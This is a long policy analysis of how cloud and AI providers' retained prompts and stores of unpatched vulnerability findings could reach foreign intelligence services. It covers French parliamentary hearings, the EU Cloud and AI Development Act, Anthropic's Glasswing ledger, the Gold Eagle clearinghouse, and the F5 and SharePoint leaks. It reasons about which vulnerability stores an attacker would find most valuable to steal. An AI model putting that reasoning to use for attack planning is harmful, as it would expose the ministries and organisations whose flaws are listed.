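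The court's order didn't affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR) because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. It required the company to stop deleting data, but not to start recording data it had never stored. This is good evidence that ZDR protects against civil lawsuits and other demands for existing records. It is little evidence of protection against intelligence orders, which can require a company to collect new data.

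### Catching attackers without keeping a target

Anthropic's argument for logs is strong but incomplete. A state that uses Claude to break into 50 organisations harms people who never agreed to any retention terms, and a filter that keeps no record of earlier requests might miss the attack. But logging mostly benefits possible victims elsewhere, while the customer whose code is in the log bears the risk that it will be seized or stolen, so a ministry can refuse to send its code even if it believes the monitoring works.

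PSP and EFS reduce this conflict considerably because monitoring can continue after the provider gives up its copy. They work best when the customer is honest and the attacker is an employee, a thief with a stolen login or an agent that has exceeded its instructions. If the customer is the attacker, EFS may send the warning to the attackers themselves. OpenAI's limited signal helps in that case because the company can suspend an account without reading its prompts, but it would have to act on an alert that it cannot check against the text.

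That may be why both companies decide who is eligible. A large American bank is easy to approve, but a foreign government is harder because it may include both a ministry fixing its login page and an intelligence service looking for flaws in someone else's, and their prompts can look much the same. The foreign ministries with the most to lose if a provider keeps logs could therefore find it hardest to get an exemption.

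## European hosting and contractual promises

On 10 June 2025, two Microsoft France executives testified to a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. The Sénat's hearing notice, *Convocation* (2025), lists them as Anton Carniaux, head of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, the senators were asking about data that reaches Microsoft through UGAP, an agency that buys for schools and town halls.

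As Kunert reported for The Register, the inquiry asked Carniaux to guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without the French government's explicit agreement. "No," Carniaux said, "I cannot guarantee that, but, again, it has never happened before." The inquiry's report, quoted in Brussels Signal's *Digital vassals* (2025), records the same refusal. The question was about citizens' data, but the answer would be the same for a list of software flaws.

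Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, testified to the same National Assembly inquiry on 13 May 2026, the day after Mensch. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), she said Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority, but there had been one case involving a private company in the past three years. In 2025 Microsoft had told the senators that no European company had been affected, according to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*. De Bilbao did not say where the private company was based, so both statements may be true.

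Cyrielle Chatelain, the deputy writing the inquiry's report, asked whether a company that has lost every appeal is legally required to hand over the data. De Bilbao talked about court challenges and technical obstacles. Amazon's Arnaud David called the question hypothetical. Only Google's Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes said plainly that his company obeys judges. Chatelain took the other answers to mean yes, which is also the natural reading of American law.

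### What the contracts promise

Microsoft's main promise is to keep European customers' data in the EU. Lagarde told the senators that Microsoft had guaranteed this by contract since January 2025, whether the data is stored, in transit or being processed, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. This prevents routine copies in the United States and keeps the data away from the courts of any other country it might have passed through. But an American order, secret or public, could still require Microsoft to retrieve the data from Paris. Such contracts usually allow disclosures that the law requires.

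Limits on staff give a little more protection. Amazon says that only European personnel handle daily operations, technical support and data centre access for its European Sovereign Cloud. An American agency therefore can't quietly approach an engineer in Virginia with access. To carry out a secret order manually, Amazon would have to involve people in Europe, who might refuse or tell their own government. But this protection is much weaker if the parent company writes the software, because an update could copy the data. *Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, a paper from the American think tank ICLE, adds that a foreign government can detain employees when they travel to pressure their employer.

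A promise to notify customers of government demands may be more useful to them in practice. De Bilbao said Microsoft passes such demands on to the customer. Suppose the invented ministry's provider hands over details of the ministry's 36 open flaws on day 10 and tells the ministry that day. If the ministry can take the affected systems offline within five days, the foreign service gets at most 180 flaw-days instead of about 1,460. A secret order removes this benefit because the provider may not warn anyone, so the ministry also can't take silence as evidence that nothing was handed over.

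A promise to challenge demands still has some value when the demands are secret, since a company can argue before the secret court without telling its customer. In 2025 Carniaux described a duty to resist requests that were "not well-founded". De Bilbao went further, saying that Microsoft had promised by contract to contest every demand in court, including FISA demands, and had once won a case over a FISA order.

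European law gives the company grounds to contest a foreign order for data. Olivia Richard, a French senator, sets out the rules in a committee report on a bill about public cloud contracts (Richard (2025), in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés*). The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not recognise a foreign court's order for personal data unless an international agreement supports it. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to take measures against foreign governments' access to non-personal data held in the EU. A list of software flaws is mostly non-personal data, so the Data Act is more relevant here. An American judge may weigh these rules but does not have to follow them.

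A legal challenge may not even delay compliance. In 2008 Yahoo fought surveillance directives issued under an earlier American law, but had to start complying while its appeal was pending. The government had threatened to fine it $250,000 a day.

Compensation is poorly suited to this kind of harm. Since 2020 Microsoft has offered to compensate people if it gives their personal data to a foreign government in breach of the GDPR, but a ministry's security flaws are not personal data. Under the 2020 terms, claimants also had to show that the disclosure took place and that the foreign government had used the data in an official proceeding against them. An intelligence service would be unlikely to supply that evidence. A ministry could negotiate a broader clause, which would give the provider a financial reason to resist disclosure, but the ministry could claim only for disclosures it knew about.

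The GDPR requires companies that process personal data for others to accept audits, and since January 2025 EU financial rules have given banks the right to inspect suppliers of critical services. An auditor can check that the servers are where the contract says, that only approved staff log in, and that deleted data is really gone. These checks help catch carelessness, which may well expose more data than spies do. Audits are much less useful against a secret order, because the provider could not show the auditor the order and might have to hide any copying it led to.

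Philippe Latombe, who chaired the deputies' inquiry, asked the companies whether they gave data to American agencies under Section 702. Google could give only the broad numerical range that federal law allows. Amazon's David said the company's published figure of zero disclosures for businesses and governments outside the United States also covered secret demands. Latombe didn't see how a company could publish an exact count of demands it had to keep secret.

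### Who owns the operator

All these promises come from a company that an American court can punish, so some European buyers look for a different owner or operator.

The American company still controls the machines in an ordinary regional data centre through its own management software, so its duties under American law stay the same.

A "sovereign" subsidiary has an American owner but operates separately. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026. Julien Lépine, Amazon's cloud representative in France, told the deputies that it is physically and operationally separate from the rest of Amazon's cloud, that nobody outside the EU has operational control, and that it could keep running if Europe were cut off from the world. But Amazon still owns it, and a parent company can normally replace a subsidiary's directors. An American court may consider that enough control over the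 data to order its disclosure. Amazon could argue that its rules and hardware prevent it from opening a customer's data. Richard considers data held by American companies' foreign subsidiaries to be within reach of the CLOUD Act, so a ministry would be relying on an argument that might fail in court.

The third arrangement is a European-owned operator that licenses American technology. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's cloud software in France. De Bilbao said Microsoft has no shares in Bleu and no operational control over it, and that Bleu's services are physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. S3NS, controlled by the French defence company Thales, does the same with Google's technology. Google has an observer's seat at S3NS, with no vote or veto.

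In December 2025 S3NS obtained SecNumCloud, a French security qualification that requires protection from foreign law as well as from hackers. Geraud de Lescazes told the deputies that Google itself could not qualify because it is an American company.

An American court would have little basis for ordering Microsoft to produce Bleu's data. But Orange, Capgemini and Thales do business in the United States, so a court could plausibly claim jurisdiction over them and then ask whether they control the data their French companies hold. Those companies have a firmer tie to the United States because they rely on American licences and updates. Microsoft acknowledged in 2025 that a break in American technology links would affect Bleu, according to PPC Land. Using a licensed operator therefore protects much better against an order for data than against an export ban.

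European hosting offers protection only if the European operator runs the model itself. A ministry that keeps its code on Bleu but sends each file to Anthropic for scanning gains almost nothing, since Anthropic still receives the code. The operator can run only the models that their makers will license to it.

European-owned hosting costs more and sometimes takes longer to set up. Richard cites the French national auditors' finding that SecNumCloud services cost 25–40% more than the same provider's unqualified ones. In 2019, France chose Microsoft to host the Health Data Hub, a national store of medical data for research. The Sénat's *Urgent action required to avoid going off the rails* says documents obtained by the Senate inquiry suggest that a French host could have met the security requirements but would have taken five to eight months longer. Microsoft was supposed to be a two-year stopgap,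 but six years later the data had still not moved. The inquiry called the decision "a clear error, if not a political mistake".

If outside attackers already know one of the invented ministry's flaws, delaying the security scan by five to eight months to wait for a French host gives them roughly another 150 to 240 flaw-days. A leak on day 10 would add about 1,460. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of such a leak from the foreign host is at least 10–16% and the French host removes that risk. If attackers know five flaws, the chance would have to be at least 50–80%.

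### The Cloud and AI Development Act

France's rules apply only to France. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) that would set common ones. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes it as a regulation that would apply directly in every member state and that borrows from SecNumCloud. It would sort cloud services into four "assurance levels", which ICLE summarises:

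1. Level 1 allows foreign control, with limited safeguards.
2. Level 2 also allows it, but the provider must run the service through an EU-based structure. It must also show that it has taken measures to prevent a foreign government from getting customer data, disrupting the service or making the provider apply foreign sanctions.
3. Level 3 bars providers under foreign control, unless the Commission has recognised their home country and they meet the Level 2 conditions. It also adds EU citizenship requirements for staff.
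4. Level 4 has no exception for recognised countries. A foreign country must also be unable to "materially influence" how the important software develops or who fixes its security flaws.

Public bodies would have to use at least Level 1. They would need Level 2, 3 or 4 for more sensitive work, which covers defence, policing, border control and justice, as well as critical sectors such as energy, health and banking. The level would depend on a risk assessment by their government, which the Commission could overrule. A public body could buy a lower level if no adequate service existed or the cost was disproportionate. The Commission estimates that about 10% of public-sector uses would need Level 3 or 4.

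Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud looks designed for roughly Level 2, and could reach Level 3 only if the Commission recognised the United States. Bleu and S3NS have a good case for Level 3 but would struggle at Level 4, because Microsoft and Google decide how the underlying software develops. An American AI model would presumably raise the same problem, even on a French operator's machines, if assessors treat the model as important software.

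Level 2 may be the hardest to interpret, because "prevent" could mean either a guarantee or reasonable measures, such as encryption keys that only the customer holds. Carniaux could not guarantee that Microsoft would keep data from the American government, so Microsoft might pass only if reasonable measures are enough. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, is sceptical of encryption as a substitute for a sovereign provider, partly because customers usually keep their keys in the cloud too.

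The proposal is not yet law. Digital Policy Alert's *Access to cloud and data markets across the EU and the US* listed it as under deliberation in June 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve it, and either can demand changes.

### Can anyone escape foreign control?

ICLE argues that no provider of major cloud or AI services can honestly promise freedom from foreign pressure. A European company still buys foreign chips and software, borrows from banks that fear American sanctions, and may have customers abroad. ICLE cites the Canadian order against OVHcloud and says a Level 4 certificate would not have preserved access to Anthropic's newest models in June.

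ICLE wants the top levels to depend on security measures (customer-held keys, zero-retention systems and vetted staff) rather than nationality. It also wants them to distinguish allies from adversaries instead of EU from non-EU companies. It argues that an American firm ordered to act against an ally would resist, appeal and delay. That argument is reasonable for sabotage or a public cut-off but weaker for espionage, where a company must argue in secret and may have to comply in the meantime. Being an ally also gives limited protection, since France was on the NSA's leaked 2010 list.

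The criticism also treats every foreign dependence as if it exposed data. A French cloud that runs on American chips could lose its supply of new ones, but supplying the chips does not give the chipmaker a copy of the army's code. To judge the risk of leakage, the ministry mainly needs to know which companies can read the data and which governments can give those companies orders. A European operator with no American owner, customers or staff offers fairly good protection on both points, even though an export ban would still hurt it.

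Supporters of the strict levels also reply that most public services don't need them. French senators took this view in December 2025, when Richard's committee examined the bill requiring all public data to be hosted where foreign law can't reach it. They limited the requirement to sensitive data, exempted towns with fewer than 30,000 people and postponed it until 2030. ANSSI had advised them that foreign powers are more interested in some public data than in the rest, and that small towns face less risk.

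That makes sense for a town's parking records. Software flaws are harder to sort this way, because thousands of towns may run the same program, and a flaw in one copy is usually in all of them. The company that writes the program may be private, and CADA would not directly bind private companies. The Commission could later extend the duty to assess these risks to critical private sectors, as Jones Day notes in *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026). Until then, a company whose software ran in 2,000 town halls could scan the code with any AI provider it chose.

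## Project Glasswing and Gold Eagle: who holds the unpatched flaws that AI finds

A ministry that never sends code to a foreign AI provider may still depend on software whose unpatched flaws are in that provider's records. Town halls, banks and armies all run open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and Anthropic, an American company, searches that code for flaws with its own models. It had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

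### Who takes part in Glasswing

Project Glasswing, the programme that gives selected defenders access to Mythos, began on 7 April 2026 with about 50 organisations. Quartz (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco and the bank JPMorgan among them. In June Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access to the model.

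Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a *Financial Times* list of their countries, which includes France and India. So Anthropic was adding French organisations to the programme three weeks after Mensch told deputies that Mythos must not scan the army's code, though nothing suggests the army was one of them.

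At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic said the partners had wanted this, partly because they feared attackers would target known participants. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. In May Anthropic began letting partners share findings with regulators, industry groups, maintainers and the public, as long as they allowed time for patching. American banks in the programme were already passing findings to smaller banks outside it. This helps the smaller banks, but it also gives more organisations the details of each flaw.

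### From the model to the maintainer

Anthropic reports the flaws it finds in open-source code to maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after each project. Anthropic (2026) describes the process on a public dashboard. The model first produces "candidates", which are suspected flaws that nobody has checked. Anthropic passes some of them to six outside security firms, which reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer. It sends others straight to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for every candidate.

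The maintainer then has 90 days before Anthropic publishes the details, if the report was sent in 2026. From January 2027 the limit will be 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, according to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. The company can allow more time, for example when a fix is unusually complex. If the maintainer releases a patch first, Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users can install the patch.

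Until then, Anthropic holds a complete file on each flaw, which would leave an attacker who obtained it little to work out. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the file's contents: the project, the place in the code, a description, technical details, steps to reproduce the problem, and a fingerprint of the proof-of-concept that triggers the flaw.

The public sees much less. For each file, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the contents, in a public ledger. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the file, anyone can check that the company has not altered it. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity to the ledger after contacting the maintainer, and names the project only when the disclosure period ends. A foreign intelligence service reading the ledger would learn roughly how many serious flaws Anthropic knows about,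 but not where they are. To find out, it could break into Anthropic, the firm that checked the report, or the maintainer's email.

### Flaws in private code

Glasswing partners and other customers also search their own code. In the first month, the original partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. The ledger does not list these flaws (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*), so outsiders can't tell how many remain open.

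Some partners' code is public, including the code for Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Whether outsiders can read the code that contains a flaw matters more to a spy than who found it.

How much Anthropic holds about a customer's private code depends on how the customer bought the model. Claude Security's hosted list of findings can outlast the 30-day logs. That list now includes findings from Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest flaw-finding model. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans have been able to use Mythos 5 for Claude Security scans since August, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

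Companies seem to repair their own code faster than volunteers repair open-source projects. In the three weeks after Claude Security's release, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. A business can assign its engineers to a fix right away, whereas Anthropic has to wait for a maintainer to read the report.

### The backlog in the public ledger

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates in open-source code, and 7,349 findings had entries in the ledger. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at a company that sells data on software flaws, went through them in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown:

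| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Garrity called 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings a "staggering failure". He also noted that the number marked fixed had risen by only 15 since September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates. The criticism is too harsh on the fixes, because Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 reported flaws that maintainers have patched, up from 421 at the time of Garrity's September review. The ledger probably lags because Anthropic waits for a time after a patch comes out before revealing the flaw. The dashboard also shows that 4,458 of the 5,087 reports maintainers had received were still open.

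Some of those reports are wrong or trivial, so a thief who stole the whole list would have to discard a lot of it. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly, and it warns that these may contain false positives. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities. He confirmed six as low severity and had not yet judged the other nine. Claude also tends to overstate severity. It rated 91.5% of one group of flaws as critical or high, but maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

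The flaws that maintainers have not heard about may be more valuable to a spy, because nobody has started to fix them. The ledger lists only 193, but the dashboard implies many more. The six firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real and reported 1,862 to maintainers, which leaves up to 4,147. The true number is lower, since the confirmed total includes flaws that others had already reported, and Anthropic may have reported some of the rest to maintainers directly. Still, Anthropic says it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they lack the capacity to report. These flaws are zero-days, and perhaps only Anthropic and its contractors know about them.

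### Why the stock of open flaws grows

The number of open flaws at any moment depends on how fast people find them and how long each one stays open. When the stock is steady, the relationship is exact:

**open flaws = flaws reported per day × average days to fix one**

Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, according to a mailing list message that quotes its dashboard (Openwall, 2026). By 2 November, 164 days later, it had reported 5,087, or about 21 more a day. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. If that average held for all the reported flaws, about 300 would be open at any time (21.3 × 14). The actual number is 4,458, about fifteen times as high.

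The two-week average evidently reflected the flaws that maintainers fixed quickly, as it could not yet include those they would leave for months. The number of reported but unpatched flaws also grew over this period, because Anthropic reported 21 a day while maintainers patched about three.

Better security at Anthropic would make the list of unpatched flaws harder to steal without shortening it. Halving the average repair time would eventually halve the number of flaws a thief could get in one break-in. Buying a better scanner without hiring people to make repairs increases that number.

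Anthropic's new deadlines will reduce the number of unpatched flaws that are kept secret, but won't necessarily get any fixed. At its current pace, it would hold at most about 960 reported but unpublished flaws if it published each one within 45 days. The real number will be higher, because the deadlines do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed and maintainers can get extensions. Any flaw published before it is patched becomes available to every attacker at once. Anthropic said in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some serious flaws had already passed the 90-day limit. It gave their maintainers another 30 days and will start publishing the reports in January.

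### Gold Eagle

If several AI companies report flaws in the same programs, maintainers waste time on duplicates. To address this, the White House created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle under Executive Order 14409 and launched it on 14 July 2026.

Gold Eagle is managed by the Treasury, the Department of War, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's civilian cyber-defence agency. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Wiley Rein, describes how it works. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure can submit flaws that AI has found, along with possible fixes. Gold Eagle checks the reports, merges duplicates and decides which need urgent attention. CISA then contacts the software's maker through VINCE, a disclosure platform run by Carnegie Mellon University. Gold Eagle is also meant to coordinate scanning,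 so that companies do not all search the same code.

Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, unlike China's requirement to report flaws within two days, and Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. Anthropic says it supports Gold Eagle. Its published disclosure policy covers open-source code and private code that it has permission to research, but not everything its customers scan. Under that policy, a foreign ministry's private findings would not reach Gold Eagle unless the ministry had authorised Anthropic to do the research.

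The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies that submit flaws some protection from lawsuits, along with confidentiality and relief from competition law, if the submission qualifies. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and Wiley Rein advised companies to look for protection in Gold Eagle's contract terms or government policies if the Act lapsed. A company should check whether the Act is in force before relying on it.

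Experts called the government's promises about Gold Eagle overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first, according to Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*. Leaks are a more basic worry, because when Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A month later, CISA and the Treasury introduced the reporting tool, which identifies duplicates and helps to check reports, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Both tasks probably require a fairly detailed description of each flaw.

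The NSA, which both spies on foreign networks and helps protect American ones, is part of the Department of War. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* names the department, not the NSA, as a manager of Gold Eagle. The NSA could plausibly get the reports through the department, but the department's role does not show that the agency's hackers can read them.

### Could the government keep a submitted flaw for spying?

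The wording of the 2015 Act is fairly reassuring for companies whose submissions fall under it. Federal agencies may use the information they receive "solely" for listed purposes, which include protecting computer systems, identifying threats and flaws, preventing serious harm and prosecuting certain crimes, but not hacking a foreign ministry.

The Act still allows the information to reach intelligence agencies. It provides for sharing with several departments, including the Department of Defense, which contains the NSA, and with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. An analyst who learns that a particular program has a serious flaw could suggest that colleagues examine that program, and they might then appear to find the flaw independently. Outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. A submission that falls outside the Act, or comes after the Act has lapsed, lacks even the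 Act's protection.

The government also has a general procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a zero-day or keep it secret. The White House published its rules in November 2017. An agency that finds or obtains a new flaw sends it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends either telling the maker or keeping the flaw secret. If other agencies object and the disagreement can't be settled, a board of intelligence, police, military and civilian agencies decides, by vote if necessary. The board weighs how widely people use the product and how likely others are to find the flaw against what agencies could learn by exploiting it. Each year, it reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

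The published rules favour disclosure in most cases. According to the first public figures, the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, including ten it had first reviewed in an earlier year. It did not publish the number it kept secret. A board that discusses flaws individually would probably struggle to handle thousands of submissions from AI companies.

The board may never review most flaws in Gold Eagle. The 2017 rules treat a flaw as publicly known, and therefore outside the process, once the product's maker knows about it. That makes sense for deciding whether to tell the maker, but a flaw can stay unpatched for months after the maker learns of it. The process does not stop an agency from using the flaw during that time.

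An agency could gain a head start without formally keeping any flaw secret. Suppose it sees reports on the 30 flaws in open-source components that the invented ministry uses. If maintainers take 14 days to patch each flaw and the ministry takes ten more to install the patch, the agency has 24 days to exploit each one, or 720 flaw-days in total. The ministry would be exposed during that time even though the government had told every maker promptly.

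The procedure is even less reassuring to a foreign ministry when the flaws are in its private code. If American agencies learned of the ten flaws in the ministry's own programs, they would have no American users to protect, so the usual reasons for disclosure would hardly apply. The NSA would be very unlikely to tell a foreign defence ministry about a way into the ministry's network that nobody else was likely to find.

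### How often two parties find the same flaw

A secret flaw loses value when someone else finds it. Before AI models could find such flaws, two studies tried to measure how often that happened. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined more than 200 zero-day exploits in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) and estimated that outsiders discovered 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other software in *Taking Stock* (2017) and estimated a rate of 15–20% a year.

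The figures differ partly because RAND studied exploits that their owners had tried to keep secret, while the other study used flaws that people had reported. On either estimate, a stolen list would have kept most of its value after a year, because outsiders would have found only 6 to 20 of every 100 flaws on it.

Anthropic now says that its policy relied on rediscovery being unlikely, and that this is no longer true. It reports that the same flaws turn up more often as models improve, but it gives no rate. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google's Project Zero, which hunts for flaws in other companies' software, will also cut its disclosure period, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Both organizations are making burdensome policy changes, which makes it more likely that rediscovery is in fact becoming more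 common.

Anthropic's ledger offers some direct evidence. By September, Anthropic had revealed 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before it reported them, equal to about 9% of the 202 then marked fixed. VulnCheck also describes a case in which the company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, well before Anthropic reported it. The 9% is not comparable with the older yearly rates, because it covers only revealed flaws and because a maintainer can remove a flaw by accident while rewriting code.

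Duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a flaw that matches another of its own findings, and counts flaws already known elsewhere as "withdrawn", so Garrity seems to misread the rise as further evidence that outsiders are finding flaws first. The duplicates may still be evidence of rediscovery. They make up more than a fifth of the ledger, so Claude often finds the same flaw more than once, and a similar model used by someone else might well find it too. It is also possible that one search recorded the same flaw twice.

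In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) rejects the common view that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and criticises Anthropic for asking people to trust it without publishing details. If other models are as good, Anthropic's list of flaws in public code is less exclusive than it looks.

### Is this a concentration risk?

For open-source software, the answer is yes, though the danger fades faster than the list's size suggests. The 5,087 reports concern 680 projects. A thief who broke into one project's private reports would get, on average, about seven unpatched flaws reported by Anthropic, while one who broke into Anthropic could get all 4,458, plus the confirmed flaws it has not reported and thousands of unchecked candidates. Gold Eagle could become an even larger target if several AI companies send it their findings.

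A rival state can download the same open-source code and run its own model, so it does not need Anthropic's list to start looking for flaws. The list would save it the slow work of checking them, which also limits Anthropic. It would also show which flaws defenders already know about. A spy could use those quickly, before a patch arrives, and save any flaws not on the list for later.

There is little sign so far that attackers are using these flaws widely. Garrity traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. This is reassuring about ordinary crime but much weaker evidence about intelligence services, which use flaws sparingly and try not to be noticed.

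Secret code is different because a rival cannot scan code it does not have. Suppose someone steals the list of the invented ministry's 40 flaws, of which 30 are in public components and ten are in private code, and the thief's own model could have found 20 of the public ones. The theft reveals the other ten public flaws and all ten private ones. If the model improves enough to find all 30 public flaws, the theft still reveals the ten private ones. Better models elsewhere therefore make Anthropic's public ledger less sensitive over time, but they reduce the value of a customer's private findings much less.

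For a foreign government, the findings in Claude Security and the prompts that cloud companies retain are probably a larger concentration risk than the open-source backlog, though they attract less attention. VulnCheck and others can count the backlog, argue about it and press Anthropic to clear it, but outsiders can't do the same for those findings and prompts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Glasswing partners with flaws of their own to fix, so a break-in at one of them could expose its own weaknesses and its customers'.

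## Thefts and leaks from stores of vulnerability data

In October 2025 the American company F5 disclosed that hackers working for a state had stolen details of unpublished flaws in its software, which governments rely on. F5's BIG-IP products sit between an organisation's servers and the internet, where they direct traffic and control who can log in. *Threat Brief*, by the security research team Unit 42, put the number of machines behind internet-facing BIG-IP systems at more than 600,000.

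### F5: stolen notes and stolen code

F5 noticed the intruders on 9 August 2025, by which time they had "long-term, persistent access" to some of its systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025). They stole some of BIG-IP's source code along with the notes on flaws. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that they also took some customers' configuration data and that the break-in has been linked to a China-based espionage group. Investigators found no sign that the intruders had altered F5's code or reached its customer databases.

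F5 is not an AI provider, but otherwise the theft seems to meet all four conditions for a leak. F5 disclosed the breach 67 days after noticing the intruders on 9 August. The same day, according to BeyondMachines, it released patches for 44 flaws, including those whose details were stolen. If the intruders already had details of all 44 flaws on 9 August, they had about 2,950 flaw-days before customers could install a patch, twice as many as in the invented ministry's leak on day 10. The true figure could be lower, because the stolen notes may have covered only some of the 44 flaws, or higher, because the intruders had been inside long before F5 noticed. They could also use the same flaws against every organisation that ran the affected products.

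F5 also told American law enforcement and "government partners" about the breach. It probably told them well before October, in which case American agencies had time to prepare while a foreign ministry with the same equipment did not know about the breach.

Attackers were exploiting a new zero-day in BIG-IP's login component in September 2026, according to *F5 Patches Critical BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited for Unauthenticated RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026). *Hackers deploy Linux rootkit on F5 BIG-IP APM devices* (Markovic, 2026), published that month, describes attackers hiding malware in the memory of these devices, where disk scans would miss it. Neither attack has an established link to the 2025 theft. The stolen code could have helped someone find the new flaw, but anyone who buys a BIG-IP device can study it too.

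Patches made the stolen notes nearly useless against customers who installed them, but the stolen code and configuration data kept their value.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft gives about 100 security companies advance details of unpatched flaws through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), so that their products can block attacks as soon as a flaw becomes public. These details can include proof-of-concept code.

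In May 2025 the Vietnamese researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest. Microsoft told MAPP members about the flaw on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* (Outlook Business). Attacks began on 7 July. They compromised more than 400 systems at government agencies, companies and educational institutions in North America, Europe and Asia, as Red Hot Cyber (2025) reported.

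The timing is suspicious because the first attacks came before Microsoft released its first patch on 8 July, so the attackers could not have worked out the flaw from the patch. A leak from MAPP would explain how they knew, though it is still only a suspicion. The contest had already shown that SharePoint had a serious flaw, and a capable team could have found it independently in the following weeks. The first patch also failed to fix the problem completely, which gave attackers more time whether or not anyone had leaked the details.

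In 2012 Microsoft expelled the Chinese company Hangzhou DPtech from the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) for disclosing proof-of-concept code without permission. After the SharePoint attacks, Microsoft limited early access to vulnerability information for companies in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to MAPP. According to Windows Central, they now get a general written description when the patch comes out, but no proof-of-concept code.

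On the narrow reading of China's reporting rules, these companies would not have to report a flaw in Microsoft's software, because they did not make the software. Microsoft evidently did not want to rely on that reading. It restricted all of them because of the law they operate under, without having to show which one, if any, had leaked.

A foreign ministry could reason the same way about an American AI provider. It need not wait for proof that American agencies have secretly demanded its data. But caution would mean losing its scanner, a greater loss than the bit of goodwill Microsoft lost among a dozen security companies.

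### Ten open flaws at Mozilla

Mozilla keeps reports of unfixed flaws in a restricted part of its Bugzilla database. An intruder got in with a password that a privileged user had reused on another website that had been breached. According to Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015), the intruder had access from at least September 2014, and possibly from a year earlier.

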